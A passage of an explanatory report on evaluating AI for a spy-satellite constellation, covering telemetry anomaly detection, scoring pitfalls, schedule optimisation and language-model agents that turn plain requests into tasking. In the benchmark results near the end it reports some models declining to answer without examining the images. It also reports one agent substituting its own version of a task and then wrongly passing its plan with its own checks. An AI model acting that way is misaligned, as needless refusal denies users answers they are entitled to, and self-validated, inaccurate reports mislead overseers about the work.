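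Mission 1 has 76 channels and 118 anomalies, and Mission 2 has 100 channels and 31 anomalies. The data also include "rare nominal events", such as planned manoeuvres and resets, which look odd but are harmless. Mission 2 has 613 of these. Detectors are trained on the first half of each mission and tested on the second, so no later data is used in training. The engineers gave top priority to finding events and avoiding false alarms, ahead of identifying the right subsystem and channels. They ranked precise timing near the bottom.

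The table shows some of the best results, along with a newer detector from *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026).

| Detector | Mission and channels | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemanom, adapted by Kotowski and colleagues | 1, six channels | 0.999 | 0.424 | 0.786 |
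| The same | 1, all channels | 0.050 | 0.870 | 0.061 |
| Windowed isolation forest, run by Kotowski and colleagues | 2, eleven channels | 0.951 | 0.940 | 0.949 |
| Five-standard-deviation rule, run by Kotowski and colleagues | 2, all channels | 0.203 | 0.972 | 0.241 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | 1, all channels | 0.852 | 0.408 | 0.700 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | 2, all channels | 0.721 | 0.621 | 0.698 |

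Telemanom is a neural network that forecasts telemetry. On six channels it almost never raised a false alarm, though it missed more than half of the events. On all the channels, the great majority of its alarms were false. More channels give more chances for error, and a false detection in one often spreads to others. An agency that tested a detector on only a few channels could badly overestimate how well it would work on a whole satellite.

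The best method on all of Mission 2's channels, ahead of the neural networks, was a simple rule that flagged any reading more than five standard deviations from the average. But the scores by Kotowski and colleagues also count harmless rare events, such as planned manoeuvres, as things to detect, so a method can score well while missing the faults an operator needs to find. When they scored anomalies alone, no method could reliably pick out the nine in the Mission 2 test data.

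Newer results look better, but Alcarria and colleagues retrained their detector every month and tested it on the next month, so their scores cover different periods from the others in the table. On Mission 2, the detector also flagged about a fifth of normal time. It joined detections less than six hours apart into one event, which reduces the number of false alarms but can make each one longer.

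*Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an F0.5 of 0.78 on all of Mission 1's channels for a graph attention network, a model that learns which channels affect one another. The model trained on labelled faults, which a new satellite lacks. Some of the paper's numbers are inconsistent. On six channels the same model has an accuracy of 0.90 and a recall of 0.01, although accuracy can't exceed recall under the paper's definition. The researchers may have scored this model reading by reading instead of event by event. Another model has identical scores, to four decimal places, on two different missions, probably because of a copying mistake. The paper's ranking of the models is therefore weak evidence for choosing one.

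Other research puts the detector on the satellite, where it can react without waiting for contact with the ground. *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026) describes three approaches that were tested on the ESA data and are small enough for spacecraft processors. False alarms may matter even more on board if the satellite acts on them, for example by shutting down an instrument.

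### Scores that flatter weak detectors

For years, many researchers scored detectors with a rule called point adjustment. If a detector flags any reading during a fault, it gets credit for all of them. They reasoned that one alarm is enough to alert an operator. In an example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), the rule raised a detector's F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, from 0.32 to 0.85 without any change to the detector's output.

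The rule also gives high scores to random guessing. If 500 consecutive readings out of 10,000 belong to one fault, a program that flags 1% of readings at random has a 99.3% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of them. It then gets credit for all 500, with about 95 false alarms among the 9,500 normal readings. Its precision is 0.84, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.91. Without the adjustment, its recall would be about 0.01.

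Spacecraft engineers prefer to count whole events, but this has a different weakness. A detector that raises one endless alarm gets a perfect score, because the alarm overlaps every fault and produces no separate false alarm. Kotowski and colleagues adopted a correction proposed by Sehili and Zhang, which multiplies precision by the share of normal time that the detector leaves unflagged, so the endless alarm's precision falls to zero. Nguyen and colleagues used the uncorrected version, which is another reason not to compare their scores with those in the table.

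Researchers have proposed several replacements for point adjustment, and *Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested them with detectors that have no skill. The main test used 250 data series, and others included telemetry from NASA's SMAP satellite and Curiosity Mars rover. A single random run rarely scored well on any of the replacements. But researchers often run a model several times and publish the best result. On a measure called affiliation F1, the best of three random runs scored within 10% of the best real detector on a quarter of the 250 series, and the best of 41 did so on 98%. On measures based on precision and recall, the share was 14% or less.

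ESA's benchmark uses a modified affiliation score, but only as its last priority. Lyu did not test the benchmark's main score, the corrected event count. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) found that some measures separate real detectors from guessing up to ten times better than others. Some developers have already changed their practice. *PaAno* (2026), for example, drops point adjustment. A buyer such as the NRO could protect itself by choosing the measure in advance, asking how many runs a company made, and including a random detector in every comparison.

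### Satellites with no history

A new satellite has no past telemetry from which a model could learn what is normal. Alcarria and colleagues designed their detector for this case. It trains on one month of unlabeled telemetry and starts raising alarms in the second month. Retraining took about 17 minutes a month for Mission 1 on an ordinary processor, so this kind of model does not need a GPU cluster.

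Their test is easier than a real launch in two ways. They chose a different type of model for each mission after studying all its data, which nobody has in the first month. They suggest starting with a generic detector and choosing a more suitable model later, but generic detectors did poorly in their early trials. The ESA recordings also don't necessarily begin at launch, because Kotowski and colleagues picked periods with interesting anomalies. In a real first month, the satellite unfolds its antenna, switches on its instruments and changes its orbit. A model trained on that month would learn patterns that soon end, and it might later flag normal operation as a fault.

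A fault present since launch, such as a heater that has never worked properly, is harder to detect because the model learns it as normal. Alcarria and colleagues remove extreme readings before training, which filters out brief spikes but probably not a fault that lasts all month. Engineers can catch some of these faults by comparing the satellite's readings with its ground-test records, but they still need fixed limits based on the hardware's design.

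The NRO may have an advantage in checking new satellites because its constellation is built in batches, so each new satellite can be compared with many nearly identical ones. It could test a shared model by training it on data from most of the satellites, then replaying the telemetry of one left out of training, starting from the first day after launch. The agency has not said whether it does this. The method can miss a defective part shared by the whole batch, because every satellite would look normal compared with the others.

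## Deciding which satellite collects what

Once a satellite has passed checkout, it joins a constellation that must divide its time among competing requests. *Earth Observation Satellite Scheduling Models*, a 2026 review of civilian research, also describes more demand for data than the available satellites can supply. Scolese said that the NRO can easily verify its tasking software but can't easily prove that a plan is the best one. Civilian studies mostly support him. They also show that engineers can often calculate how far a plan might be from the best, and that a plan with a high score may still serve its users badly.

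### From request to image

When an analyst at a military command needs a picture of a port, the NGA ranks the request against other requests for images, as the NSA does for signals. The NRO's systems then work out which satellites will pass within view of the port, fit the request into a schedule and send commands to the chosen satellite. The satellite turns, takes the image and sends it to the ground, where software processes it for the analysts. The agencies have not published how they turn priorities into numbers or how often the NRO rebuilds its schedule.

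Mason told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that the larger constellation needs new ways of setting priorities and tasking satellites, and that NRO and NGA systems must be integrated. A scheduler that produces a new plan every few minutes helps little if people update the priorities by hand once a day. On its own, the NRO can test whether its software follows the priorities it receives, but not whether those priorities are right.

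### When one sensor directs another

In tipping and cueing, one sensor detects something (the tip) and another is directed to look at it (the cue). For example, a signals satellite might pick up radar emissions from a ship whose AIS transmitter has been switched off. The emissions give a rough position, and an imaging satellite then photographs that patch of sea. The signals satellite covers a wide area but doesn't show what the ship looks like, so it is paired with the imaging satellite, which shows detail over a small area.

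The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence wrote in its questions to Mason that tipping and cueing between satellites had grown by "orders of magnitude" in recent years, and that the NGA and the NRO each have their own specialists building the models that coordinate collection. Mason was not familiar with the details but promised to avoid duplication. Separate teams may also miss problems that appear only when both sets of models compete for the same satellite. Scolese described "collection agents" that would go further, monitoring gaps in information and directing satellites towards urgent new military priorities.

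A scheduler has to decide whether each tip is worth following. Suppose a radar detection has a 30% chance of being a warship, and an image of a warship is worth 20 points. Following the tip has an expected value of 6 points, so a routine image worth 7 is the better choice. If the true chance is 40%, the expected value is 8 and following the tip is better. The right choice therefore depends on accurate probabilities, but the image models that Lehmann and colleagues tested became overconfident as image quality fell.

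*Learning-Based Planning for Improving Science Return of Earth Observation Satellites* (Breitfeld, Candela and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of a small version of cueing on a single satellite. A look-ahead sensor scans the path ahead and helps steer the main radar. Each radar measurement uses 5% of the battery, which regains 1% at each step, so the radar has to stay off about 80% of the time. The software must choose between measuring what is below now and saving power for something better ahead.

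In one test on real cloud images, a clear view scored 100 points, partial cloud 10 and full cloud 1. The best simple rule without the look-ahead sensor scored 75% of the highest possible total, and a similar rule with it scored 87.5%. When the aim was to find storms, the sensor raised the result from 65% to 83%. The simulation did not include the time and power needed to turn the radar, so the gain on a real satellite would probably be smaller.

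### Scheduling as an optimisation problem

In the simplest version, each request *i* has a priority value pᵢ. The variable xᵢ is 1 if the schedule includes the request and 0 if it doesn't. The scheduler looks for the choices that give the highest total:

maximise p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + pₙxₙ

A satellite can observe a target only while the target is in view, a period called the visibility window. It needs time to turn between targets, and its power and storage are limited. A full model therefore also assigns a satellite and a time to each request.

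Turning between targets can take a large part of a satellite's pass. *EOS-Bench* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a public collection of 13,900 test problems for satellite schedulers. Its standard agile satellite needs about 12 seconds to turn 10 degrees, 25 seconds for 30 degrees and 40 seconds for 60 degrees. Zigzagging between targets wastes time that the satellite could spend collecting, so the order of the observations matters as well as which ones are chosen.

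The number of possible schedules grows very quickly with the number of requests. There are about a billion ways to accept or reject 30 requests, and about 10³⁰ ways for 100. In one of Yin and colleagues' settings, 100 satellites share 500 requests over 24 hours, and each request has an average of 8.5 opportunities. Since each request can also be left out, there are up to about 10⁴⁹⁰ combinations before the software removes those that conflict.

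Exact solvers avoid checking every combination by calculating an upper limit on the value of a whole group of schedules. They discard the group if the limit is no higher than the value of a schedule they have already found. This works well on small problems, but researchers class satellite scheduling as NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an exact method that stays fast on every large case. Yin and colleagues tested an exact solver with only 3 satellites and 100 requests. Its running time rose sharply as the planning period grew from 12 to 72 hours, and it often hit the time limit. They did not attempt exact solutions for 100 satellites and 2,000 requests. A faster solver could handle somewhat larger problems, but its running time would eventually become too long as well.

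The location of the targets also affects how much requests conflict. When Yin and colleagues scattered the 500 requests around the world, conflicts between requests covered 1.4% of the satellites' time, compared with 7.8% when they clustered the requests in regions. An intelligence agency's targets probably cluster around a limited number of countries and crises, so a test with evenly scattered targets would be too easy.

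### Exact solvers, simple rules and learned schedulers

The quickest alternative is a greedy rule, which builds a schedule one request at a time without revising earlier choices. Search methods start from complete schedules and try to improve them. For example, simulated annealing makes small random changes and sometimes accepts a worse schedule, to avoid stopping at one that no small change can improve when better ones exist. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on simulated problems and receives a reward for each valuable observation. Training can take hours, but the finished model produces a schedule quickly.

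On Yin and colleagues' small problem, simulated annealing came closest to the exact solver. On their 100-satellite problem, the search methods did best, followed by reinforcement learning and then greedy rules. However, the search methods took much longer as the problems grew. In a separate test with up to 20 satellites and real cities as targets, reinforcement learning took less than 10 seconds.

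The differences between scheduling methods can be small. In a clustered problem with 3 satellites and 200 requests, the exact solver reached a total value of about 1,034 before it ran out of time. Greedy rules scored between 1,021 and 1,028, depending on how much power and storage the satellites had. That is about 1% lower, though the conditions were not identical. In the test with real cities, most methods completed about 84% of requests once there were 20 satellites. A more sophisticated scheduler helps most when many requests compete for the same satellites.

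*Towards Realistic Earth-Observation Constellation Scheduling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed simulation of how satellites turn, charge and use their sensors. The researchers trained a neural network, AEOS-Former, on example schedules and then on the best of its own attempts. A rival reinforcement-learning method, designed for a simpler model of satellites, completed under 4% of requests, compared with about 1% for random choices. The researchers had to adapt the rival methods to their simulator, which may have disadvantaged them. Even so, a scheduler that does well on a simplified problem needs another test with realistic physics.

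The schedulers described so far plan for the whole constellation together. In *Distributed Observation Scheduling and Sensor Fusion For Large Agile Constellations*, Niziolek, Draves and colleagues (2026) divided 108 simulated satellites into teams that bid for targets, and each target went to the highest bidder. This removes the need for a central scheduler on the ground, which could fail or lose contact.

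| Study and problem | Method | Result | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breitfeld and colleagues: one satellite avoiding cloud | Best greedy rule | 87.5% of the highest possible total | Microseconds per decision |
| The same | Reinforcement learning | 98.7% | Microseconds per decision |
| The same satellite looking for storms | Best greedy rule | 82.6% | Microseconds per decision |
| The same | Reinforcement learning | 94.7% | Microseconds per decision |
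| Wang and colleagues: 1–50 satellites, 50–300 requests | Best earlier method, a hill-climbing search | 19.4% of requests completed, using 149 watt-hours | Not reported |
| The same | AEOS-Former | 19.3% completed, using 41 watt-hours | About 48 GPU-hours of training |
| Niziolek and colleagues: 108 satellites, up to 64 targets in view | Bidding between teams | Within 1% of a central scheduler's score | About 57 rounds to remove all conflicts |

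The percentages measure different things, so they do not show that one study's scheduler is better than another's. Reinforcement learning did very well on a single satellite, where the only choice was when to measure, but the evidence that it works for large constellations is weaker.

### How close is a schedule to the best?

Software can quickly check that a schedule obeys the rules by confirming, for each observation, that the target is in view, the satellite has time to turn, and enough power and storage remain. The check works equally well on a schedule from a neural network, and nobody needs to understand how the network chose it. The model of the satellite may be wrong, but the NRO will soon find out from whether the satellite collects the image. This supports Scolese's view that verification is straightforward. Showing that no better schedule exists is harder, because it means ruling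 out all the others.

A satellite might have 60 seconds to observe three targets. Target A is worth 10 and takes 40 seconds, including turning. B and C are each worth 7 and take 30 seconds. Choosing the most valuable target first means observing A, which leaves 20 seconds, too little for B or C, so the total is 10. The best schedule is B and C, for a total of 14. Choosing by value per second would also lead to A, since A earns 0.25 a second and the others earn 0.23.

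Anyone can find the best schedule for three targets by trying them all. For 2,000 targets, engineers can calculate an upper bound, a total that no schedule can exceed. One way is to pretend that the satellite can collect a fraction of a target for the same fraction of its value. The best plan is then to take targets in order of value per second until time runs out. That means all of A and 20/30 of B:

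10 + (20/30) × 7 = 14.67

Every real schedule is still allowed under these looser rules, so none can be worth more than 14.67. Engineers can therefore prove that the schedule with only A achieves at least 10/14.67, or 68%, of the best value, without knowing the best schedule. (The true figure is 10/14, or 71%.) The schedule with B and C is worth 14, which is at least 95% of the best value. Because the values are whole numbers, no schedule can be worth more than 14, so B and C must be the best choice.

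Solvers use the same idea with the full set of limits. A solver that runs out of time can still report its best schedule and an upper bound, and the gap between them is the most that schedule could fall short of the best possible one. Some of Yin and colleagues' search and reinforcement-learning runs scored higher than the exact solver, but only because the solver had run out of time. As they point out, those runs had not beaten a proven best schedule. Wang and colleagues compared methods with one another rather than with an upper bound, so a completion rate of 19% could be close to the best achievable rate or far below it.

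Bounds can also be too loose to help. Suppose a 60-second pass has two targets, each worth 10 and taking 40 seconds. The satellite can collect only one, so the best total is 10, but the fractional bound is 15 because it counts half of the second target. Judged against that bound, a perfect schedule could appear to be as much as a third short. Engineers can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases, but this takes more computing.

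Breitfeld and colleagues had an exact benchmark because they worked with recorded images. Their program had data on the satellite's whole path, including parts the look-ahead sensor had not yet reached. It worked backwards from the end and recorded, for each image and each of 101 battery levels, the action that led to the highest total. One day of data gives 8.7 million pairs of image and battery level, which a computer can handle. For 200 satellites with shared targets, the battery levels alone have about 10⁴⁰¹ combinations, which is too many to compute.

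Proving that a large schedule is the best possible may therefore remain infeasible, as Scolese suggested, but a proof that it is within 5% of the best would often be enough. A buyer could write such a figure into a contract, and testers could verify it. The NRO has not said whether it calculates such bounds.

### Whether the score reflects what users need

A bound only applies to the priority values in the model. If target A were worth 15 instead of 10, the best schedule would collect A alone instead of B and C. An error in the priorities can therefore do more harm than a poor scheduling method.

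Yin and colleagues give each request a fixed value, which counts toward a schedule's total in full or not at all. They acknowledge that this leaves out data quality and timing, and that one image may not fully satisfy a request. *Edge Intelligence for Satellite-based Earth Observation* (2026) instead bases the value of an observation on image quality, which is better for an analyst who has to identify a vehicle but may be worse for a commander who needs a rough picture within ten minutes.

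The results of Niziolek and colleagues show that testing a scheduler only by its score can be badly misleading. Replacing central scheduling with bidding between teams lowered the score by less than 1%. But the system was meant to track moving targets, and the share it tracked to within 5 kilometres fell from 35% to 19%. To fix a target's position well, the system needed two satellites to observe it at the same time. Repeated observations of a target raised the score even if they were not simultaneous, and giving each target to a single team made simultaneous pairs less common.

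A single score that combines several aims can also hide large differences. One version of Wang and colleagues' network completed 24.7% of requests and used 149 watt-hours, while the final version completed 19.3% and used 41. Their combined scores were almost identical, at 6.29 and 6.28, but an operator with plenty of power would much prefer the first version. Testers should report completion, speed and power separately, and ask users which they would trade for the others.

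Mason told the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence that it should judge future collection by the speed, persistence and resilience of the intelligence delivered, not just by the number of satellites launched. A sum of priority values doesn't directly measure any of those three qualities. To check that sum against users' needs, the NRO and its partners could give users the images from two competing schedules, without saying which software produced each schedule, and ask which set answered their questions better.

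### Surprise requests and lost satellites

The best schedule may become a poor one within an hour. *A Constraint Programming Model* (2026) lists weather and last-minute requests as reasons to replan in real time, and every useful tip from another satellite is also a last-minute request. *Task-Driven Three-Layer Distributed Scheduling for Emergency Earth Observation in Large Low-Earth-Orbit Constellations* (2026) describes a suitable test of replanning for constellations of up to 500 satellites. The satellites start with a routine schedule, and emergency requests arrive in waves while they carry it out. Each scheduling method gets the same requests and can change only the future activities that are still adjustable.

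The test also penalises disruption and changes to the plan. If the penalties are too high, the scheduler will ignore emergencies, but if they are too low, it will keep cancelling routine work and some users may never get their images. The right balance is a policy choice, so the NGA and the NSA would need to help set it.

Learned schedulers may need retraining when the rules change. *Deep RL for Fast Long-Horizon Operations Scheduling* (2026) describes one for NASA's Carruthers Geocorona Observatory. In a readiness test before launch, a blackout period moved by three days, which made a plan covering several weeks unusable. The science team had 12 hours to replace it. Retraining the model takes about five hours on a workstation with one GPU, and the simulated runs that follow take another half hour. That is fast enough for a science mission but far too slow for a target that will disappear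 in minutes, and the retrained model also needs retesting.

Schedules may also need to change when satellites are lost. Mason expects a constellation of many small satellites to lose capability more gradually than a few large ones would, but that depends partly on the scheduler. Testers can remove satellites from a simulation partway through a plan and compare the resulting schedule with one made knowing about the loss in advance. They should remove groups as well as single satellites, because an attack or a shared defect could disable every satellite with a particular sensor. Niziolek and colleagues designed their bidding system partly to cope with losses, but their simulation assumed that satellites in view of each other received every message, and they left resilience to failures for future research.

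### Whether an adversary can predict collection

Satellites follow regular orbits, and other countries can track them with radar and telescopes. An adversary who knows when a satellite will pass can move equipment under cover. More satellites leave shorter gaps between passes, and Scolese said the larger and more varied fleet makes it much harder to hide activity. But a satellite can pass over a place without observing it, so an adversary would also like to predict what each satellite is scheduled to observe.

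A scheduler that always picks the highest total can make this easier. If the 60-second pass with three targets occurs every day and the values stay the same, the satellite will collect B and C every time and never observe A, the most valuable of the three. An adversary who noticed the pattern could move equipment there. If the scheduler instead chose A at random on a quarter of the passes, the average total would fall from 14 to 13, a loss of 7%, but nobody could rely on A being unobserved. Raising A's value after each missed pass would also lead the satellite to observe it eventually, but an adversary might learn that pattern too.

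Cueing creates another weakness, because an adversary who learns which signals attract an imaging satellite can transmit them from an empty stretch of sea and keep the satellite busy while something happens elsewhere. Ordinary tests do not look for this. Yin and colleagues measure value, completion, balance between satellites, timeliness and running time, none of which would reveal a predictable schedule. The NRO could test for predictability by giving a separate team the satellites' orbits and a record of past collections, then measuring how often the team correctly predicts which targets the satellites will miss. The team could also plant false signals in a simulation to measure how much useful collection they displace.

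## Plain-language requests and AI agents

The schedulers described so far take a list of targets, times and priorities as input, so someone has to turn users' questions into entries on that list. Scolese wants AI to make this process conversational instead of "complex and manual", partly through AI agents. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by calling other software, so testers have to check what it does as well as what it writes.

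### What the NRO is fielding, trying out and hoping for

The agent framework is furthest along. Scolese said in May 2026 that the NRO was "in the process of fielding" it, so parts of it may already be in use. It is meant to coordinate actions across NRO systems and search for data in the agency's own tools and in outside sources. He did not say which systems the agents can reach, which language models they use, or whether they can send commands to a satellite.

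The interface that turns ordinary language into system requests is an experiment. Scolese mentioned it while describing trials of system design and engineering as a service, so its first users may be engineers who plan satellite systems rather than analysts who want pictures. He spoke of "deploying" the interface, but he had just said the NRO still needs to reach the point where it can translate plain-language requests instantly.

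Scolese described the collection agents as a future aim. They would direct satellites towards gaps in information, while other software would combine streams of reports and alert people to unusual activity. The NRO's summary of the speech mentions conversational tasking but no agents. In April, the NRO (2026) had written that AI already lets its new satellites adapt their tasking and operate autonomously. That doesn't require a language model, since an ordinary scheduler can also adapt a plan.

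### One request, step by step

Suppose an analyst looking at a map types "watch this port for new ships until Friday". (The NRO has not published its own procedure, so this example is invented.) First, a language model turns the sentence into a structured request. A civilian system that finds large underwater waves in satellite images, described in *ISW-Agent* (2026), needs at least a sensor, a region, a start time and an end time before it can fetch an image. Watching a port takes a few more fields:

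| Field | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The harbour at the centre of the map | "this port" |
| Start | Tuesday, 14:00 | Assumed |
| End | Friday, 00:00 | "until Friday" |
| Sensor | Radar | Assumed, because radar works at night and through cloud |
| Time between images | Six hours | Assumed |
| What to report | Ships absent from the previous image | "new ships" |

Only half of these values come from the analyst's words. In *ISW-Agent*, the language model proposes some values, fixed settings supply others, and the user gets a question when the target is unclear or information conflicts. *LAP* (2026), a proposed standard for connecting agents to scientific instruments, also returns missing values as questions. But an interface that asked about every blank would be no quicker than a form, so its designers must decide which blanks can safely have a default.

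Next, the request has to pass checks on permissions and physical limits, such as whether the analyst is allowed to request images of the port and whether a radar satellite will pass over it before Friday. *Satellite Intelligence* (2026), a survey of AI for satellite constellations, warns that the standard way of connecting language models to other software does not check physical limits. It recommends that the model only propose an action, that conventional software check whether the action is possible, and that flight software or a human operator authorise it under rules set in advance. This way, the model never judges how risky its own proposal is.

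The request then goes to the scheduler, where it competes with others. Taking an image every six hours from Tuesday afternoon would require ten images, and the scheduler might accept eight of them. Software marks the ships in each image and compares the results with those from the previous image. A language model then writes a summary, such as "three new ships arrived". The summary should also mention the two missing images, because a ship could have come and gone in the gaps.

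### Valid requests with the wrong meaning

The analyst might have wanted to know about warships that don't normally use the port, including any that arrive on Friday. The request above stops as Friday begins and counts every returning ferry as new. It still passes a format check, because the region exists, the end comes after the start and the sensor is on the list. It also passes the physics check, so the satellites collect the images. Both checks compare the request with fixed rules, and they can't compare it with the analyst's intention because that isn't recorded anywhere.

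Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues (2026), in *OrbitTAMP*, measured this kind of error in commands for a spacecraft that inspects another one at close range. They chose each request first and then generated a command for it from a template, so they knew the right answer. They also let the model leave a field blank if the command did not mention it. GPT-5.6 Terra recovered the whole request for 98 of 100 commands in each of three sets. One of the sets was in a clipped radio style that the team had not used when writing its instructions to the model.

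Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, recovered between 70 and 78. When software pointed out the errors it could detect and let Qwen correct them up to twice, its score on one set rose from 75 to 88. More corrections did not help, because most of the remaining errors were valid requests with the wrong meaning.

Such errors can go unnoticed when the system still produces a feasible plan. Takubo and colleagues also tried a parser that used fixed rules instead of a language model. On the radio-style commands, it led to a feasible flight path in 85 of 100 cases, but only 60 of those paths did what the command asked.

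GPT-5.6 Terra's 98% score probably overstates how well it would handle real requests, because each command in the test had one right answer. An analyst who asks for "new ships" may not have decided what counts as new.

One remedy is to show the user the interpretation before acting on it. In *LAP*, free text is turned into a proposed task, and nothing changes on the instrument until the proposal is confirmed. The NRO's software could reply, "Radar images every six hours until midnight on Thursday, reporting any ship that was not in the previous image", and the analyst would probably spot both mistakes. It could also offer a choice of interpretations. When Takubo and colleagues had Qwen produce five interpretations instead of three, the right one was more often among them, but Qwen did not pick it more often. A person might choose better, though the researchers did not test this.

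### Checking the end state and the steps

Testers often give an agent a scripted task and check what has changed at the end. In *τ-bench* (2024), an early example, the agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a shop's database. When the task is to return an item, the agent passes only if it records the return with the right order and payment method, changes nothing else in the database, and tells the customer the right sums. An NRO version could use a copy of the tasking system and require exactly one new request with the right fields. An agent that filed the request correctly but also cancelled another user's request would fail.

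An agent can also reach the right answer by luck. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 12 published benchmarks for agents that work with maps and satellite data. On one multiple-choice test, models without tools scored about 37%. LLaMA-4 scored 44.9% even though it got only 1.3% of its tools' settings right.

Testers therefore inspect the intermediate steps too, but a list of the tools used cannot explain every failure. *GISAgentBench* (2026), which covers mapping tasks, labelled the causes of 1,381 failed runs. The agent missed a necessary step in 28.3% of them and did the right steps in the wrong order in 18.4%. In another 14.1%, it did every required step in a valid order and still got the wrong result. Testers would need to check the settings and data at each step to explain these failures. The agent's own account of its reasoning can also help,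 if it is accurate.

Choosing the right tools is much easier for AI agents than getting the right answer. On ThinkGeo, a benchmark of questions about satellite images, GPT-4o chose the right tool in 67.7% of steps but correctly answered only 9.8% of the questions about optical images. *RSure-Agent* (2026) reports 23.9% for a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A good set of tasks includes some that the agent should refuse, such as counting small boats in an image too coarse to show them. Only three of the 12 benchmarks that Angelidis and colleagues reviewed had any impossible tasks, and none measured whether an agent's confidence matched its accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also tests agents by rewording instructions, making tools time out and changing date formats, none of which should affect the result. NRO testers could ask for the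 same watch on the port in ten different phrasings and check that the agent produces matching structured requests.

### Why testers repeat each task

The same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. If it succeeds with probability p on each run and the runs are independent, it succeeds on k runs in a row with probability pᵏ. Researchers call this measure pass^k. For an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, the probability of eight successes in a row is

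0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66

or 66%. To have a 95% chance of eight in a row, it would have to succeed on about 99.4% of runs. Eight successes also prove little by themselves, because the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 31%.

Some developers report pass@k instead, which counts a task as solved if any of k runs succeeds. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that this does not show whether an agent succeeds consistently. Pass@k suits jobs such as writing software, where people can test several attempts and keep the best. It is less suited to satellite imaging, because a ship may have left before a second attempt.

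Testers can estimate pass^k from more than k runs by calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds on 9 runs out of 10, there are 45 ways to choose eight runs, and 9 of these avoid the failure, so the estimate for k = 8 is 20%. If all 10 runs had succeeded, it would have been 100%. Because a single run can change the estimate this much, testers need many more runs or an average over many tasks.

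Failures cluster on particular tasks. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o completed 61% of *τ-bench*'s shop tasks in a single run, but only 25% eight times in a row. If every task had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 2%.

*EarthRecord* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in newer models, which answered each question about satellite data three times. Claude Opus 5.5 was right on 88.8% of single runs and answered 85.4% of the questions correctly all three times. If all the questions had been equally hard, the second figure would have been about 70%. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 was less consistent. It was right on 62.1% of single runs but answered only 41.2% of the questions correctly all three times.

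An average success rate of 95% can describe two very different agents. One always succeeds on 95 tasks out of 100 and always fails on the other five, so testers can find those five and tell users to avoid them. The other fails one run in 20 on every task, and users can't predict which run will fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference by calculating (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the agent's success rate on that task, and averaging the results. The first agent scores 1 and the second scores 0.81. They found that reliability improved much less than accuracy across 15 models released over 24 months.

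Repeated runs can also show that a request is ambiguous. In one question, Zhang and colleagues asked whether winters at a site had fewer snow days after 2013. All 13 runs that defined winter as October to April or longer found a decrease, while none of the 10 that used only December to February did. GPT-6.1 Sol used the shorter winter on one run and the longer one on the other two. If the NRO's software translated a request into fields several times and the results differed, it could ask the user which version was right.

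### How well current agents do

Zhang and colleagues gave 12 models raw data from several satellites, covering 56 sites and about four decades, and asked 238 questions about changes on the ground. The models had to remove clouds, write their own analysis code and reconcile data from different sensors. Opus 5.5 did best, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol, which scored 84.1%, was within the margin of error. The six leading models gave three right answers to 92.0% of the questions they could answer by calculating from measurements in the data, but to only 61.1% of those that required them to map a change from images. Finding new ships in a port is closer to mapping a change from images.

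Some models declined too often. On questions that needed a map, such as those about forest loss or new buildings, GPT-6 Astra and two GPT-6.1 models answered "insufficient evidence" in 46% to 67% of runs, mostly without viewing an image. When they gave a substantive answer, they were right 85% to 98% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash declined too rarely. It recognised only 5 of the 36 runs in which the data were insufficient, whereas Opus 5.5 recognised 35.

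The most worrying result for an agency with many satellites came when Zhang and colleagues altered the data from one satellite, usually by scaling its readings up or down by as much as 20%. Nothing had changed on the ground, as a comparison with another satellite would have shown, but 53.5% of the answers that had been right became wrong. The agents reported the break in the data in 21% of the wrong runs and blamed the instrument in only 3.5%. An agent could therefore report a calibration fault as activity on the ground, and its summary might give the analyst no reason to doubt it.

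*AstroAgentBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can plan space missions. Five agents had two hours per case to write a plan, and separate software recalculated the geometry, timing and resources. In one kind of task, the agents scheduled 12 hours of activity for 20 to 28 satellites. GPT-5.4 did best of the agents, scoring 72.9 out of 100, while the best conventional solvers averaged 76.0. Agents beat the conventional solutions in four of the seven kinds of task, by 1 to 8 points. The GPT and Claude models in this test are older than the ones in *EarthRecord*, so current agents would probably do better.

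Stereo imaging, which needs matching pictures of a target from different angles, was much harder. Kimi K2.6 produced valid plans for all 35 test cases but averaged only 0.25 points on the stereo ones, because its images often didn't form usable pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked on its own version of the stereo task, and its own checking software found no errors in a plan that the official check rejected. Unclear documentation caused some of the stereo failures. Across all the tasks, 12.6% of runs ended with an invalid plan and another 9.1% with a valid plan that scored zero.

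| Benchmark and task | Best agent result | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues: land-change questions, three runs each | Claude Opus 5.5, 85.4% right every time | Mapping changes from images, mistaking a sensor change for a real one |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues: satellite scheduling | GPT-5.4, 72.9 points (conventional solvers 76.0) | Weak search, misread task |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues: stereo imaging | GPT-5.4, 68.9 points (conventional solvers 96.1) | Valid images that do not form pairs |
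| Takubo and colleagues: spacecraft commands | GPT-5.6 Terra, 98% of requests recovered | Valid requests with the wrong meaning (smaller model) |

Wang, Chen and colleagues ran each agent once per case, so the scores do not show how consistent the agents are. The researchers advise against relying on agents for real missions without expert review and independent checks.

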